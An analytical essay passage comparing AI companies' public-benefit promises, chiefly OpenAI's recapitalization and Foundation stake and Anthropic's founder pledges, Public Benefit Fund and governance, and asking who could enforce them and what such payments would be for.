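In 2024 news broke that OpenAI planned to remove its nonprofit's control over the company. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, pressed it to change the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, but Altman said the company would drop the capped-profit structure. He wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but no longer did in a world with many successful AGI companies.

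That September, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit would receive a stake worth more than $100 billion. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both attorneys general to reject this plan. In April, a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI had replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the coalition had serious misconceptions about OpenAI's charitable purpose.

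OpenAI completed the change, which it calls a recapitalization, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The company became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public mission alongside its duties to shareholders. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the new division of ownership:

- The OpenAI Foundation holds 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time.
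- Microsoft holds roughly 27%.
- Current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%.

All of them own the same kind of stock, and nobody's returns have a cap.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. It pays out only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in 2040, and it pays more the higher the price is above that level. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the warrant covers.

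On the same day, Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against AI's dangers. He set no deadline for spending the money.

### The two promises compared

An example with invented figures shows how the promises differ. Suppose that investors' and employees' caps add up to $1 trillion, and that the company eventually pays out everything it is worth. Under the old promise, the nonprofit gets nothing from the first $1 trillion and everything after that, while under the new one it gets 26% of the total.

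| Total value of the company (invented) | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26%, before the warrant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The two promises are worth the same to the nonprofit at about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit does better with shares below that amount and would have done better with the cap above it. Under the cap, each dollar beyond that point would have gone entirely to the nonprofit, but now 74 cents of it goes to the other shareholders. If the caps added up to a different sum, the break-even point would be 1.35 times that sum.

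The public loses most from replacing the cap with shares if OpenAI becomes one of the richest organisations in history, the outcome the cap was written for. Altman once said that a company which built AGI might capture all the future value in the reachable universe, and that it would not be okay for one group of investors to have it. Many people's wages might also have collapsed by then, so that is when they would most need a share.

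The warrant is meant to help in this case, but it cannot make up the full difference. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it issued the warrant, so a tenfold rise in its share price would take it to $5 trillion if it created no new shares. The other shareholders would then hold $3.7 trillion, compared with $1 trillion under the cap. An ordinary warrant gives its holder a share only of the rise above the set price. Even if the Foundation's warrant gave it every dollar above $5 trillion, the others would keep their $3.7 trillion, and the Foundation would have $2.7 trillion less than under the cap.

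How much this matters depends on how likely the extreme outcome is. Suppose OpenAI will be worth either $1 trillion or $20 trillion. Without counting the warrant, the cap is worth more to the nonprofit on average than the shares if the chance of $20 trillion is above about 2%. With the largest possible warrant, that threshold rises to about 9%. The shares are therefore better if the extreme outcome is a fantasy, but anyone who takes OpenAI's own account of AGI seriously should probably prefer the cap.

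Both promises fall far short of the sums in the earlier estimates. Divided among 8.2 billion people, $19 trillion is about $2,300 each. At the lower value of a statistical life, $1 million, that would compensate for a 0.23% risk of death. The $5.2 trillion from the shares is about $630 each, which would compensate for a 0.06% risk.

### Resources before AGI, or expropriation?

OpenAI's main argument for the change is that it gives the nonprofit what Taylor calls "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

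This is an advantage if the money is meant to repay people for risk. The Foundation can sell some of its shares now, or perhaps borrow against them, whereas its claim under the cap might have paid nothing for decades. The shares are also worth something even if OpenAI is only moderately profitable.

Altman's argument about competition also partly supports the shares. If several companies divide the profits from AGI, OpenAI may never be worth enough for the cap to matter, and a 26% stake would then be worth more than a right to all profits above the cap. But if the cap was that unlikely to matter, investors gained little from removing it and could have left it in place.

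OpenAI also says it needed a conventional structure to raise capital and to attract and keep staff. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies that this explains at most why new investors should have no cap, not why OpenAI removed the caps from money already invested on the old terms. Some of those investors could reportedly ask for their money back if the restructuring failed, but Mowshowitz doubts they would have, since the company's value had risen from under $200 billion to $500 billion.

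Mowshowitz thinks that the older investors received hundreds of billions of dollars of the nonprofit's property for nothing. He compares the way the attorneys general improved the deal to talking a mugger down from all of your money to half. "Nothing" is a little too strong, because Microsoft, for instance, gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, as Transformer reports. But that concession benefits the whole company, of which the Foundation owns about a quarter, while profits above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit alone.

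He puts the loss at more than $250 billion, and thinks one could plausibly argue for over $500 billion. The higher figure is as much as the whole company was worth at the time, so it depends on the price continuing to rise.

The lower figure is easier to reconstruct. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the old caps added up to about $272 billion. If OpenAI was worth $500 billion because it had an even chance of being worth $1 trillion or nothing, investors would have received $136 billion on average, leaving $364 billion for the nonprofit. The nonprofit received $130 billion and the warrant, so on these assumptions it lost $234 billion, not counting the warrant.

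However, Mowshowitz thinks Levine's estimate was too low, and OpenAI has raised more money since Levine made it. If the caps added up to $1 trillion, the same coin toss would have left the nonprofit with nothing, and the recapitalization would have been a $130 billion gift to it. The charge of expropriation therefore depends heavily on a total that Mowshowitz could only estimate. That charge is stronger if, as OpenAI said it believed, success would bring in far more than investors were owed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had written that in that case "all but a fraction is returned to the world".

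I think Mowshowitz is right that the nonprofit gave up something very valuable, though nobody can say with much confidence how valuable. As repayment for risk, the shares come sooner than money from the cap would have, but they are smaller. OpenAI could have offered the public both early and large repayment, for example by giving the nonprofit some shares immediately and keeping a cap, even a high one, on everybody else's returns.

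### What the attorneys general required

The board that agreed to the exchange for the nonprofit was also responsible for running the company. The vote was unanimous, and seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, went on to sit on the company's board as well. Because largely the same people were on both sides of the exchange, the public depended on the two attorneys general to protect its interests. Under the Windfall Clause, by contrast, an independent distributor would have had a strong reason to sue for the money it was owed.

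Both attorneys general let the deal go ahead after securing conditions, mostly about control and safety. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main ones. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

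The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement, contains similar terms and several more. OpenAI must report publicly on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's control or mission, or to moving either headquarters out of California. During that time the attorney general can investigate at the Foundation's expense, and could presumably go to court, but he has no explicit veto under the agreement. The Foundation's own board also decides whether the Foundation gives up the special shares that give it control.

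Mowshowitz is much happier with these terms than with the money. If OpenAI honours them in spirit, he thinks, they matter more than the Foundation's share of the profits. His doubt is whether anyone will use them. The directors largely defer to Altman, according to Transformer, and Robert Weissman of Public Citizen calls the Foundation's control illusory because the nonprofit has never imposed its values on the company. (Its board did fire Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days.)

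Nearly all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI, which makes the safety committee's job harder. If halting a model lowered the share price by 10%, a stake of $130 billion would lose $13 billion. The rule that directors may not consider profits in safety decisions is meant to address this conflict, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had followed it.

The California agreement contains very little about money. It does not mention the 26% stake, the warrant, the $25 billion commitment or any level of grants, and one clause excludes any understanding not written into it. It also sets no minimum for the Foundation's stake, which will shrink as a percentage if the company issues shares to others. California's attorney general relied on OpenAI's assurance that the exchange was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Delaware hired the investment bank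 Moelis as its own financial adviser, but the state's announcement does not estimate what the nonprofit's claims above the cap had been worth.

### Who can enforce the new promise

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice notes. An official elected by Delaware's voters therefore represents the girl in Azerbaijan. California's attorney general signed his agreement with OpenAI on behalf of the people of California. He and OpenAI are the only parties to it, and they must take any dispute to a court in San Francisco.

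These officials can sue if the Foundation misuses its assets or breaks its conditions. A member of the public who thinks it gives away too little probably cannot sue, because American law mostly leaves supervising charities to the state.

Elon Musk's lawsuit did reach trial. He had helped to found OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

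Musk sued too late, so the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, as Fortune (2026) explains. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He said he would appeal, The Free Press Journal reported. The judge thought an appeal would be difficult because when he should have sued is a question of fact, not law.

The verdict therefore shows how hard it is to hold a company to a promise of this kind, not that the recapitalization was fair to the public. OpenAI changed its structure in stages over many years, and a claimant who waits to see how serious the change is may run out of time to sue.

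### What the Foundation has and what it has given

By the end of 2025 the Foundation's holdings in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to further shares. The figures come from a tax filing that the New York Times obtained, and make the Foundation the largest US charity by assets, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

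The Foundation's stake has probably grown in value since. In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in a funding round that raised $122 billion, Tom's Hardware reported. At that valuation a 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion, though the round may have reduced the Foundation's percentage.

The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. That is about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year, or half a cent for each person in the world. The comparison is slightly unfair because the Foundation received its shares only in late October. IT之家 reports that it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars in the eight months to December 2026. At that rate, it would take about 17 years to commit the $25 billion, but the rate has risen quickly, so it may take much less time.

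No rule requires the OpenAI Foundation to distribute its money faster. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their investments each year, which on $167 billion would be more than $8 billion. But the legal scholar Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that, despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, so this requirement does not apply.

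The Foundation may have good reasons to go slowly. It has had little time to find projects worth billions of dollars, and if the share price keeps rising, each share it keeps will pay for more later. But OpenAI justified replacing the profit cap with shares by the value of having resources before AGI arrives. If the Foundation mostly waits, the public will have given up its claim to the largest profits and received little of the early help that was supposed to replace it.

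In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a public share sale. A stock market listing would make it easier to sell shares and spend the proceeds. A published prospectus would normally describe a warrant this important, so outsiders might finally be able to calculate how much of the old promise the new one preserves.

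## Founders' giving, public stakes and dividends

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, so its prospectus is public. Investors can sue an American company over false statements in a prospectus, so the company's lawyers have a strong reason not to make any promise sound firmer than it is. This makes the prospectus an unusually useful source on what Anthropic and its founders have committed to.

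### The founders' 80%

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to donate 80% of their wealth. By October the wording had changed slightly. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, quotes the company's share-sale filing, in which each founder pledges 80% of "their personal equity in Anthropic" to philanthropic causes. The new wording covers only Anthropic shares, so it leaves out other wealth such as cash and houses. It is also unclear when the shares should be counted. A founder who sold half her shares and then gave away 80% of the rest would have donated 40% of her original shares, but she could argue that she had kept the pledge.

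The founders held about 1.69 billion shares. At the offer price of $83, 80% of those shares were worth $112 billion, or about $14 for each person in the world. The value of that 80% fell by about $32 billion between the first trade, at $111.50 a share, and the close of the third day.

In its filing, Anthropic describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding, and their timing, amounts and recipients remain undecided (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). American courts will sometimes enforce a promise to a named charity, particularly if the charity has spent money relying on it. The founders have not named a charity, so it is hard to see who could sue to enforce the pledges.

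The founders can also choose how quickly the money reaches anyone. Sataua lists charities, private foundations and donor-advised funds (accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants) as possible routes. If the whole $112 billion went to private foundations, they would usually have to distribute 5% a year, or about $5.6 billion. Donor-advised funds have no annual minimum, so the money could stay there for decades. A lock-up agreement also restricts the founders' shares for up to a year after the prospectus, though some may become free after about six months.

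Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has explained the giving as a response to inequality. He worries about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The filing also warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Amodei did not give repayment for those risks as a reason for the founders' pledge.

### Giving away shares and keeping the vote

Founders who give away most of their shares normally lose most of their votes, but Anthropic's founders will not. A company belonging to the seven of them holds a single special share, called Class F (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share has no claim on profits, but it carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it.

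A founder keeps her say over that vote as long as she holds at least 2% of the ordinary shares she had at the listing. Each founder had about 240 million, so about 4.8 million would be enough. A founder who carried out the pledge exactly would still have about 48 million.

This power is limited. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, notes that the founders' share decides only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. If no majority of founders agrees on how to vote, their share is split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The founders lose their share once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

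One argument for this arrangement is that a founder who has given away most of her shares but kept her vote has less to gain from putting profit before safety, and investors with more to gain can't easily outvote her. But the founders wrote their control into the company's charter, which binds every shareholder, and left their giving to their own discretion, so they could change their minds about the gift and keep both the money and the vote.

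### A fund that Anthropic owns

Anthropic itself announced a Public Benefit Fund in October. It has since contributed 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, which were worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) lists large donations to nonprofits and payments to "specific populations" as possible uses of the fund.

The board may, at its discretion, add another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If the baseline is the offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the next step comes at $124.50 a share.

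The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic says it chose this form, rather than a charity, so that it could move between different kinds of giving. That flexibility leaves everyone else with less security. Two attorneys general can take the OpenAI Foundation, a separate nonprofit, to court if it misuses its assets, but it is much less clear that any public official could object if Anthropic changed its subsidiary's purpose. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) pointed out in October that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its support. In late November Anthropic was still promising details of the fund's governance and had announced no timetable for payments.

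Anthropic's employees may have the firmest promise of the three. About half take part in a programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity, at three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. Anthropic filed the plan documents with its prospectus, so an employee whose match never arrived would have written terms to rely on. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion at $95 a share.

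Anthropic says these earlier pledges and the fund together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit. Based on published share counts, the founders' pledges account for about eight of those 20 percentage points. The founders can therefore revoke about two-fifths of the total at will, and about another quarter is in a fund with no announced recipients.

### Who can hold Anthropic to its purpose

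Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI now is. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The girl in Azerbaijan is surely among the people affected if the company's warnings about existential risk are right.

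She still could not sue. Anthropic notes in its account of the Long-Term Benefit Trust that only a corporation's stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue its directors. Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in its public purpose. Shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, but in a large listed company they need at least $2 million of stock between them, or about 23,000 shares of Anthropic at $87.64 each. Even a successful lawsuit would only enforce the directors' duty to weigh her interests, which does not require them to pay her anything.

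### OpenAI's 5% for the government

OpenAI has discussed giving shares to the US government instead of a fund of its own. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), the company was in early talks in July 2026, amid rising political pressure, and Altman had argued that giving the public a financial stake was the best way to share the upside of AI. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the proposed donation at 1% to 5%. The shares would start a Public Wealth Fund, which would pass on returns from AI to citizens without using taxpayers' money. OpenAI had suggested such a fund in a policy paper that spring but had left open how to finance it.

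At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% is worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value every year, each person would get about $5 a year. (The 5% stake is a tenth of what most respondents in Landymore's survey wanted.)

As of those reports, OpenAI had made no promise that the government or a citizen could enforce. A signed agreement would only partly solve this, because the government would own the shares and could sell them and spend the proceeds on something else unless Congress had passed a law requiring it to pay a dividend.

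The government would also have a conflict of interest, because it would own part of a company it regulates (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). For example, a strict safety rule that lowered OpenAI's share price would shrink the public's fund.

### Dividends from a tax

Altman had proposed something much larger in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. The United States would tax big companies every year at 2.5% of their market value, payable in shares, and privately held land at 2.5% of its value, payable in cash. An American Equity Fund would distribute the shares and cash to every adult citizen. He estimated that within a decade each might receive about $13,500 a year.

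Under that tax, a company would hand over about 5% of its equity within two years and about 22% within ten. The stake OpenAI discussed in 2026 is therefore worth roughly two years of the tax its chief executive recommended five years earlier. The tax would also apply to every large company, including those that had never worked on AI, so it fits redistribution better than compensation.

Altman did not want people to sell or borrow against their future payments, because some would end up with nothing, and he suggested making such deals legally unenforceable. This rule is sensible if the aim is a steady income, but it would stop citizens from turning their claims into money before anyone knew how AI had turned out.

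His plan covers only Americans. Anna Yelizarova, who worked on the Windfall Trust at the Future of Life Institute, has argued for a global dividend instead. This would include the girl in the village, but no world government exists to collect the tax, so it would need either a treaty or voluntary contributions. Paying everybody a dollar a day would cost about $3 trillion a year, and Anthropic's entire Public Benefit Fund would cover nine days of that.

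### Buying a share instead

Under Bostrom's open global investment plan, people all over the world would buy shares in AI companies, so the plan needs neither a tax nor a donation. For example, Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion when it listed, so one person's equal share, among 8.2 billion people, would have cost about $183.

A share buyer gets something much firmer than anything the founders have offered. She owns the shares and can sell them the next morning, and Anthropic cannot cancel them if it changes its mind. But she could lose her $183, and Anthropic tells buyers of its ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote.

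Combining Bostrom's legal form with a donor's money would do better than either alone. Anthropic could, for example, transfer the shares in its fund directly to people. Each person in the world would get about a tenth of a share, which is a small gift but one that nobody could revoke.

### Sharing between countries

Governments and the United Nations have proposed ways to share AI's benefits among countries. In February 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries obtain skills, data and affordable computing power. The fund would amount to less than 50 cents per person in those countries. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to share its experience and products with poorer countries. The same month, the United States announced a programme to export packages of American chips, models and software,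 with public financing to help foreign customers pay for them. Like Bostrom's plan, the American programme sells access rather than giving it away.

Some benefits are easier for the giver to take back than others. Once a government has received money, it can spend it as it likes. It can use chips until they are obsolete, though it may depend on the supplier for repairs and replacements. Access to a model is the least secure, because the company that runs it, or that company's government, can end it overnight. Dennis and colleagues suggested that access might depend on a country's acceptance of safety standards, which would give the provider a reason to keep the power to withdraw it.

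### How each promise could be withdrawn

The table puts the promises in rough order of legal force, from weakest to strongest.

| Legal form | Examples | Who could enforce it | How it could end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement of intent | OpenAI's 5% stake, the proposed UN fund | Nobody | The talks fail, or donors do not contribute |
| Personal pledge | The Anthropic founders' 80% | Probably nobody | A founder changes her mind |
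| Contract | Anthropic's match for employees, a signed Windfall Clause | The other party | Both sides agree to end it, or one breaks it and pays damages |
| Charter term | The founders' vote, the trust's board seats | Shareholders, and whoever holds the special share | The board and shareholders amend the charter |
| Statute | Altman's tax and dividend | Usually the people entitled under it | The legislature repeals it or stops funding it |

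Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund does not fit neatly into any row. Unlike the founders, the company has already moved the shares, but to a subsidiary it controls.

A contract can lose its value even if nobody cancels it. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would look after the brand's social mission. Fortune (2026) reports that Unilever's market value fell by at least $20 billion in the months after boycotts over the brand's politics began in 2021. Unilever later dismissed Ben & Jerry's chief executive and then spun off its ice-cream businesses, which left the independent board with no power over Unilever.

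Even a dividend set by statute can be cut, as Alaska's, the best known, has been. In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund, whose principal the state may invest but not spend. Since 1982 nearly every resident has received an annual dividend from the earnings, but under an ordinary law, not the constitution. In 2016, when low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and each recipient got $1,022 instead of roughly twice that. A state senator and two former legislators sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017. It held that, whatever the formula in the dividend law, the legislature has to approve the money every year and the governor may veto it.

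So the fund survived intact while the payment was cut in half. The same could happen to a public fund that held shares in OpenAI. For his own plan, Altman suggested a constitutional amendment limiting how high or low Congress could set the tax. This would protect companies from a higher tax and the fund from a lower one, but guaranteeing payments to citizens would require another clause.

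## What the money is for and who would receive it

Alaskans receive a dividend because they live in a state with oil, whether or not anyone has harmed them. An AI dividend could be paid in the same way but have a different purpose. In June 2026 the US vice president, JD Vance, indicated that the White House would support government ownership of shares in AI companies. The government already owns shares in some private companies, but the income goes back to the government without being set aside for a particular use. An article in Fortune (2026) found no rules that would direct such income towards offsetting AI's harms. Prospect asked what an American AI fund would be for, noting that Norway's fund supports a generous welfare state while Alaska's pays out cash.

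### Lost work, fairness and risk

A payment from AI profits might replace wages people have lost to AI, keep a very rich economy fair whether or not anyone has lost a job, or repay people for living with the risk of a catastrophe.

| Purpose | What triggers the payment | What sets the amount | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost work | AI costs someone her job or lowers her pay | The earnings she has lost | The workers affected |
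| Fairness in a rich economy | AI makes a few people or firms extremely rich | The gap between what people have and a fair share | Anyone with less than a fair share |
| Exposure to catastrophe | A company takes a risk with other people's lives | The size of the risk | Everyone exposed, rich or poor |

These purposes differ in when the money would be owed. Payments for lost work would not be owed if AI took no jobs, and payments for risk would not be owed if AI were perfectly safe. Payments for fairness would still be owed in both cases.

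The purpose of the payment also affects a company's incentives. A company that pays for each worker it displaces can save money by automating more slowly, but not by testing its models more carefully. A charge for risk would reward careful testing, and a company that safely automated a whole profession would owe nothing.

### What the Windfall Clause would pay for

O'Keefe and colleagues write that the Windfall Clause could "compensate those rendered faultlessly unemployed" and serve as "unemployability insurance" for people whose skills AI had made worthless. By "faultlessly" they mean that the worker is not to blame, because she wanted to work and had kept up her training, but machines did every job better. They use "compensate" to mean making up for a loss, since they do not argue that the company wronged her by automating her job.

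But a company that had signed the Clause would still owe the money if AI took no jobs, because the obligation depends on its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues say the value of the Clause does not depend on any particular forecast about employment. They also object to a great concentration of wealth because inequality may be bad in itself and a handful of shareholders could gain lasting power over everyone else.

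AI could also cause mass unemployment without triggering the Clause. If 50 competing firms shared the profits from automating office work, each might earn too little to count as a windfall, and the office workers would then receive nothing under the Clause.

A signatory would owe the same amount even if AI were perfectly safe, so the Clause is mainly a payment for fairness. A distributor might use the money to support people who have lost their jobs, among other things.

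O'Keefe and colleagues also list advantages for the company. Signing could make it easier to recruit staff, and they cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. Governments might also be less inclined to tax the company heavily or seize its assets. A company with these motives can still pay what it owes, but if it owes people something for risk, it owes them that even when paying doesn't help its reputation.

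### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

The most detailed company proposal is the Economic Policy Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. It recommends what the US government should do at three levels of unemployment:

- At about 5%, the government would offer help such as wage insurance and training grants. It would also expand a system of investment accounts to give "every American a direct financial stake in the economy", perhaps including shares in AI companies.
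- At about 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and make monthly payments to people who had used theirs up.
- Above any previous peak, it would need new taxes and might need a basic income or an AI wealth fund, though Anthropic is not yet ready to advocate either.

Most of this support would begin only if AI took jobs. The investment accounts are the exception, because Anthropic wants them in place before any disruption is visible. It argues that families should share in the growth AI brings, and that the accounts need time to grow before workers have to draw on them. The first reason is about fairness and the second is about insurance against losing work. The case for all these payments would be just as strong if AI were perfectly safe.

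Anthropic addresses catastrophe in a separate safety framework. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* introduces both frameworks together and describes the safety framework as a plan for independent evaluation of AI systems and government power to block dangerous ones. In the safety framework, Anthropic (2026) says that obeying federal rules should not give a company immunity under state law. People injured by AI could then still sue, but a lawsuit would not help people who had been exposed to the danger but not injured.

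Tying payments to unemployment is practical because, as Anthropic points out, governments measure it regularly and people understand it. Nobody publishes a monthly figure for the risk of extinction. But the reasoning for compensating people for lost work is hard to confine to that one harm. In a separate list of policy ideas, which it did not necessarily endorse, Anthropic raised the possibility of taxing automation to offset "negative externalities imposed on displaced workers". Bostrom and colleagues made the same kind of argument about risk when they said that the girl in Azerbaijan should share in the benefits. If a company should compensate a worker for wages she loses because of its product, it needs a further argument for why it may expose her to a risk of death without compensation.

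OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) warns of job losses, misuse, loss of control over AI and the concentration of wealth in firms like OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. To address the concentration of wealth, it proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would pay citizens regardless of what they already owned. For loss of control, it suggests measures such as audits, incident reports and plans for containing dangerous systems. The case for the fund would therefore hold even if AI took no jobs and were perfectly safe, which makes it a payment for fairness. The paper calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", so the fund is only a suggestion.

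Futurism objects that the fund would tie the public's wellbeing to the booms and busts of the technology industry, when the government could expand unemployment insurance instead. That dependence is a serious weakness in a general safety net, but it matters less for workers who lose their jobs because AI has succeeded, since AI companies' shares should be worth a lot then.

### One payment for several debts

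A company could reply that a payment can have more than one purpose. A basic income might support people who have lost their jobs, make a rich society fairer and give everyone something in return for the risk.

One payment can satisfy several reasons for paying. If the lease and the law both require a landlord to fix a tenant's boiler, one repair is enough, because both require a working boiler. But if he has also scratched her car, fixing the boiler doesn't compensate her for the scratch.

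A single payment can often both satisfy a claim of fairness and make up for lost work. If everyone is entitled to an income of at least $20,000, then paying $20,000 to a worker with no job and no savings meets that claim and supports her while she is unemployed.

Risk is more like the scratched car. Suppose that in one year AI costs a worker $45,000 in wages and exposes her to a 1% risk of death, for which the company owes her $10,000 at the lower of the prices used earlier. A payment of $45,000 would restore her old income but give her nothing for the risk, so the company would have to pay her $55,000 to settle both debts. If it paid $45,000 and called it support for displaced workers in one report and compensation for risk in another, it would be counting the money twice.

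One way to detect double counting is to look at someone who has only one of the claims. A plumber who still has work bears the same risk of catastrophe as a worker who has lost her job. If the plumber receives nothing, none of the money paid to the worker who lost her job was for the risk.

### Everyone alive, and people not yet born

Bostrom and colleagues say that the people exposed to the risk include "at least" everyone alive when superintelligence arrives, which could also include people born later. If humanity dies out, those people will never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether someone who never exists can have a complaint. But some catastrophes would leave people alive and permanently remove human control. Later generations would be born into that world, so it is much easier to see how they are at risk.

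Paying them would be difficult. Bostrom and colleagues mention that the reachable universe might eventually support roughly 10^35 human lives, and no fund could give a meaningful sum to that many people. A fund could at least preserve its capital and spend only the earnings, as Alaska's does, so that people alive now would not spend it all.

Most of the proposals would benefit far fewer people than the risk affects. Anthropic's accounts and OpenAI's wealth fund are designed for Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation will choose which charities to support. Siddarth and Zaremba, in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, announce that the Foundation will spend an initial $250 million on research, pilot projects and other work on AI's economic effects. They are especially interested in poorer countries, but few people there will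 receive a grant.

Anthropic says it began with the United States because its headquarters are there and because Americans use Claude, its AI model, more than people in any other country. It intends the principles behind its framework to apply globally. The United States is a sensible place to start a plan about jobs, since labour law varies by country and AI will probably displace workers first where businesses use it most. Those would be poor reasons to start there with repayment for risk, because an AI catastrophe would also kill people in countries where nobody uses Claude.

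Some proposals do include everyone. The global dividend that Yelizarova defends in *The Missing Institution* would go to much the same people as a payment for risk. But she starts from the idea that AI might break the link between work and income, so she is concerned with lost work and fairness.

### Four people under the same risk

The table shows what four people might each receive if AI goes well. All four would die in the same catastrophe. One is an American with a good job and $200,000 of shares in AI companies. Another is an American who owns no shares and has just lost her job to AI. The others are a maize farmer in Malawi and an 80-year-old American who lives on her pension.

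| Source of money | Shareholder | Worker | Farmer | 80-year-old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising share prices | Yes | No | No | No |
| Support for lost work under Anthropic's plan | Only if she loses her job | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's investment accounts | Eventually | Yes, among the first | No | No |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if it starts in time |
| Founders' and foundations' giving | Only through a chosen charity | Only through a chosen charity | Only through a chosen charity | Only through a chosen charity |
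| A global dividend | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it starts in time |

If her shares triple in value, the shareholder gains $400,000. She would have gained this even if AI had been perfectly safe, but it may still make the gamble worthwhile for her under the individualist test in *Weighing Risks and Benefits*. Under that test, though, her gain does not count as a benefit to the farmer.

The worker could receive several kinds of support, most of them because she has lost her job. If she finds new work at her old salary, her unemployment benefits stop, but she still faces the risk of catastrophe.

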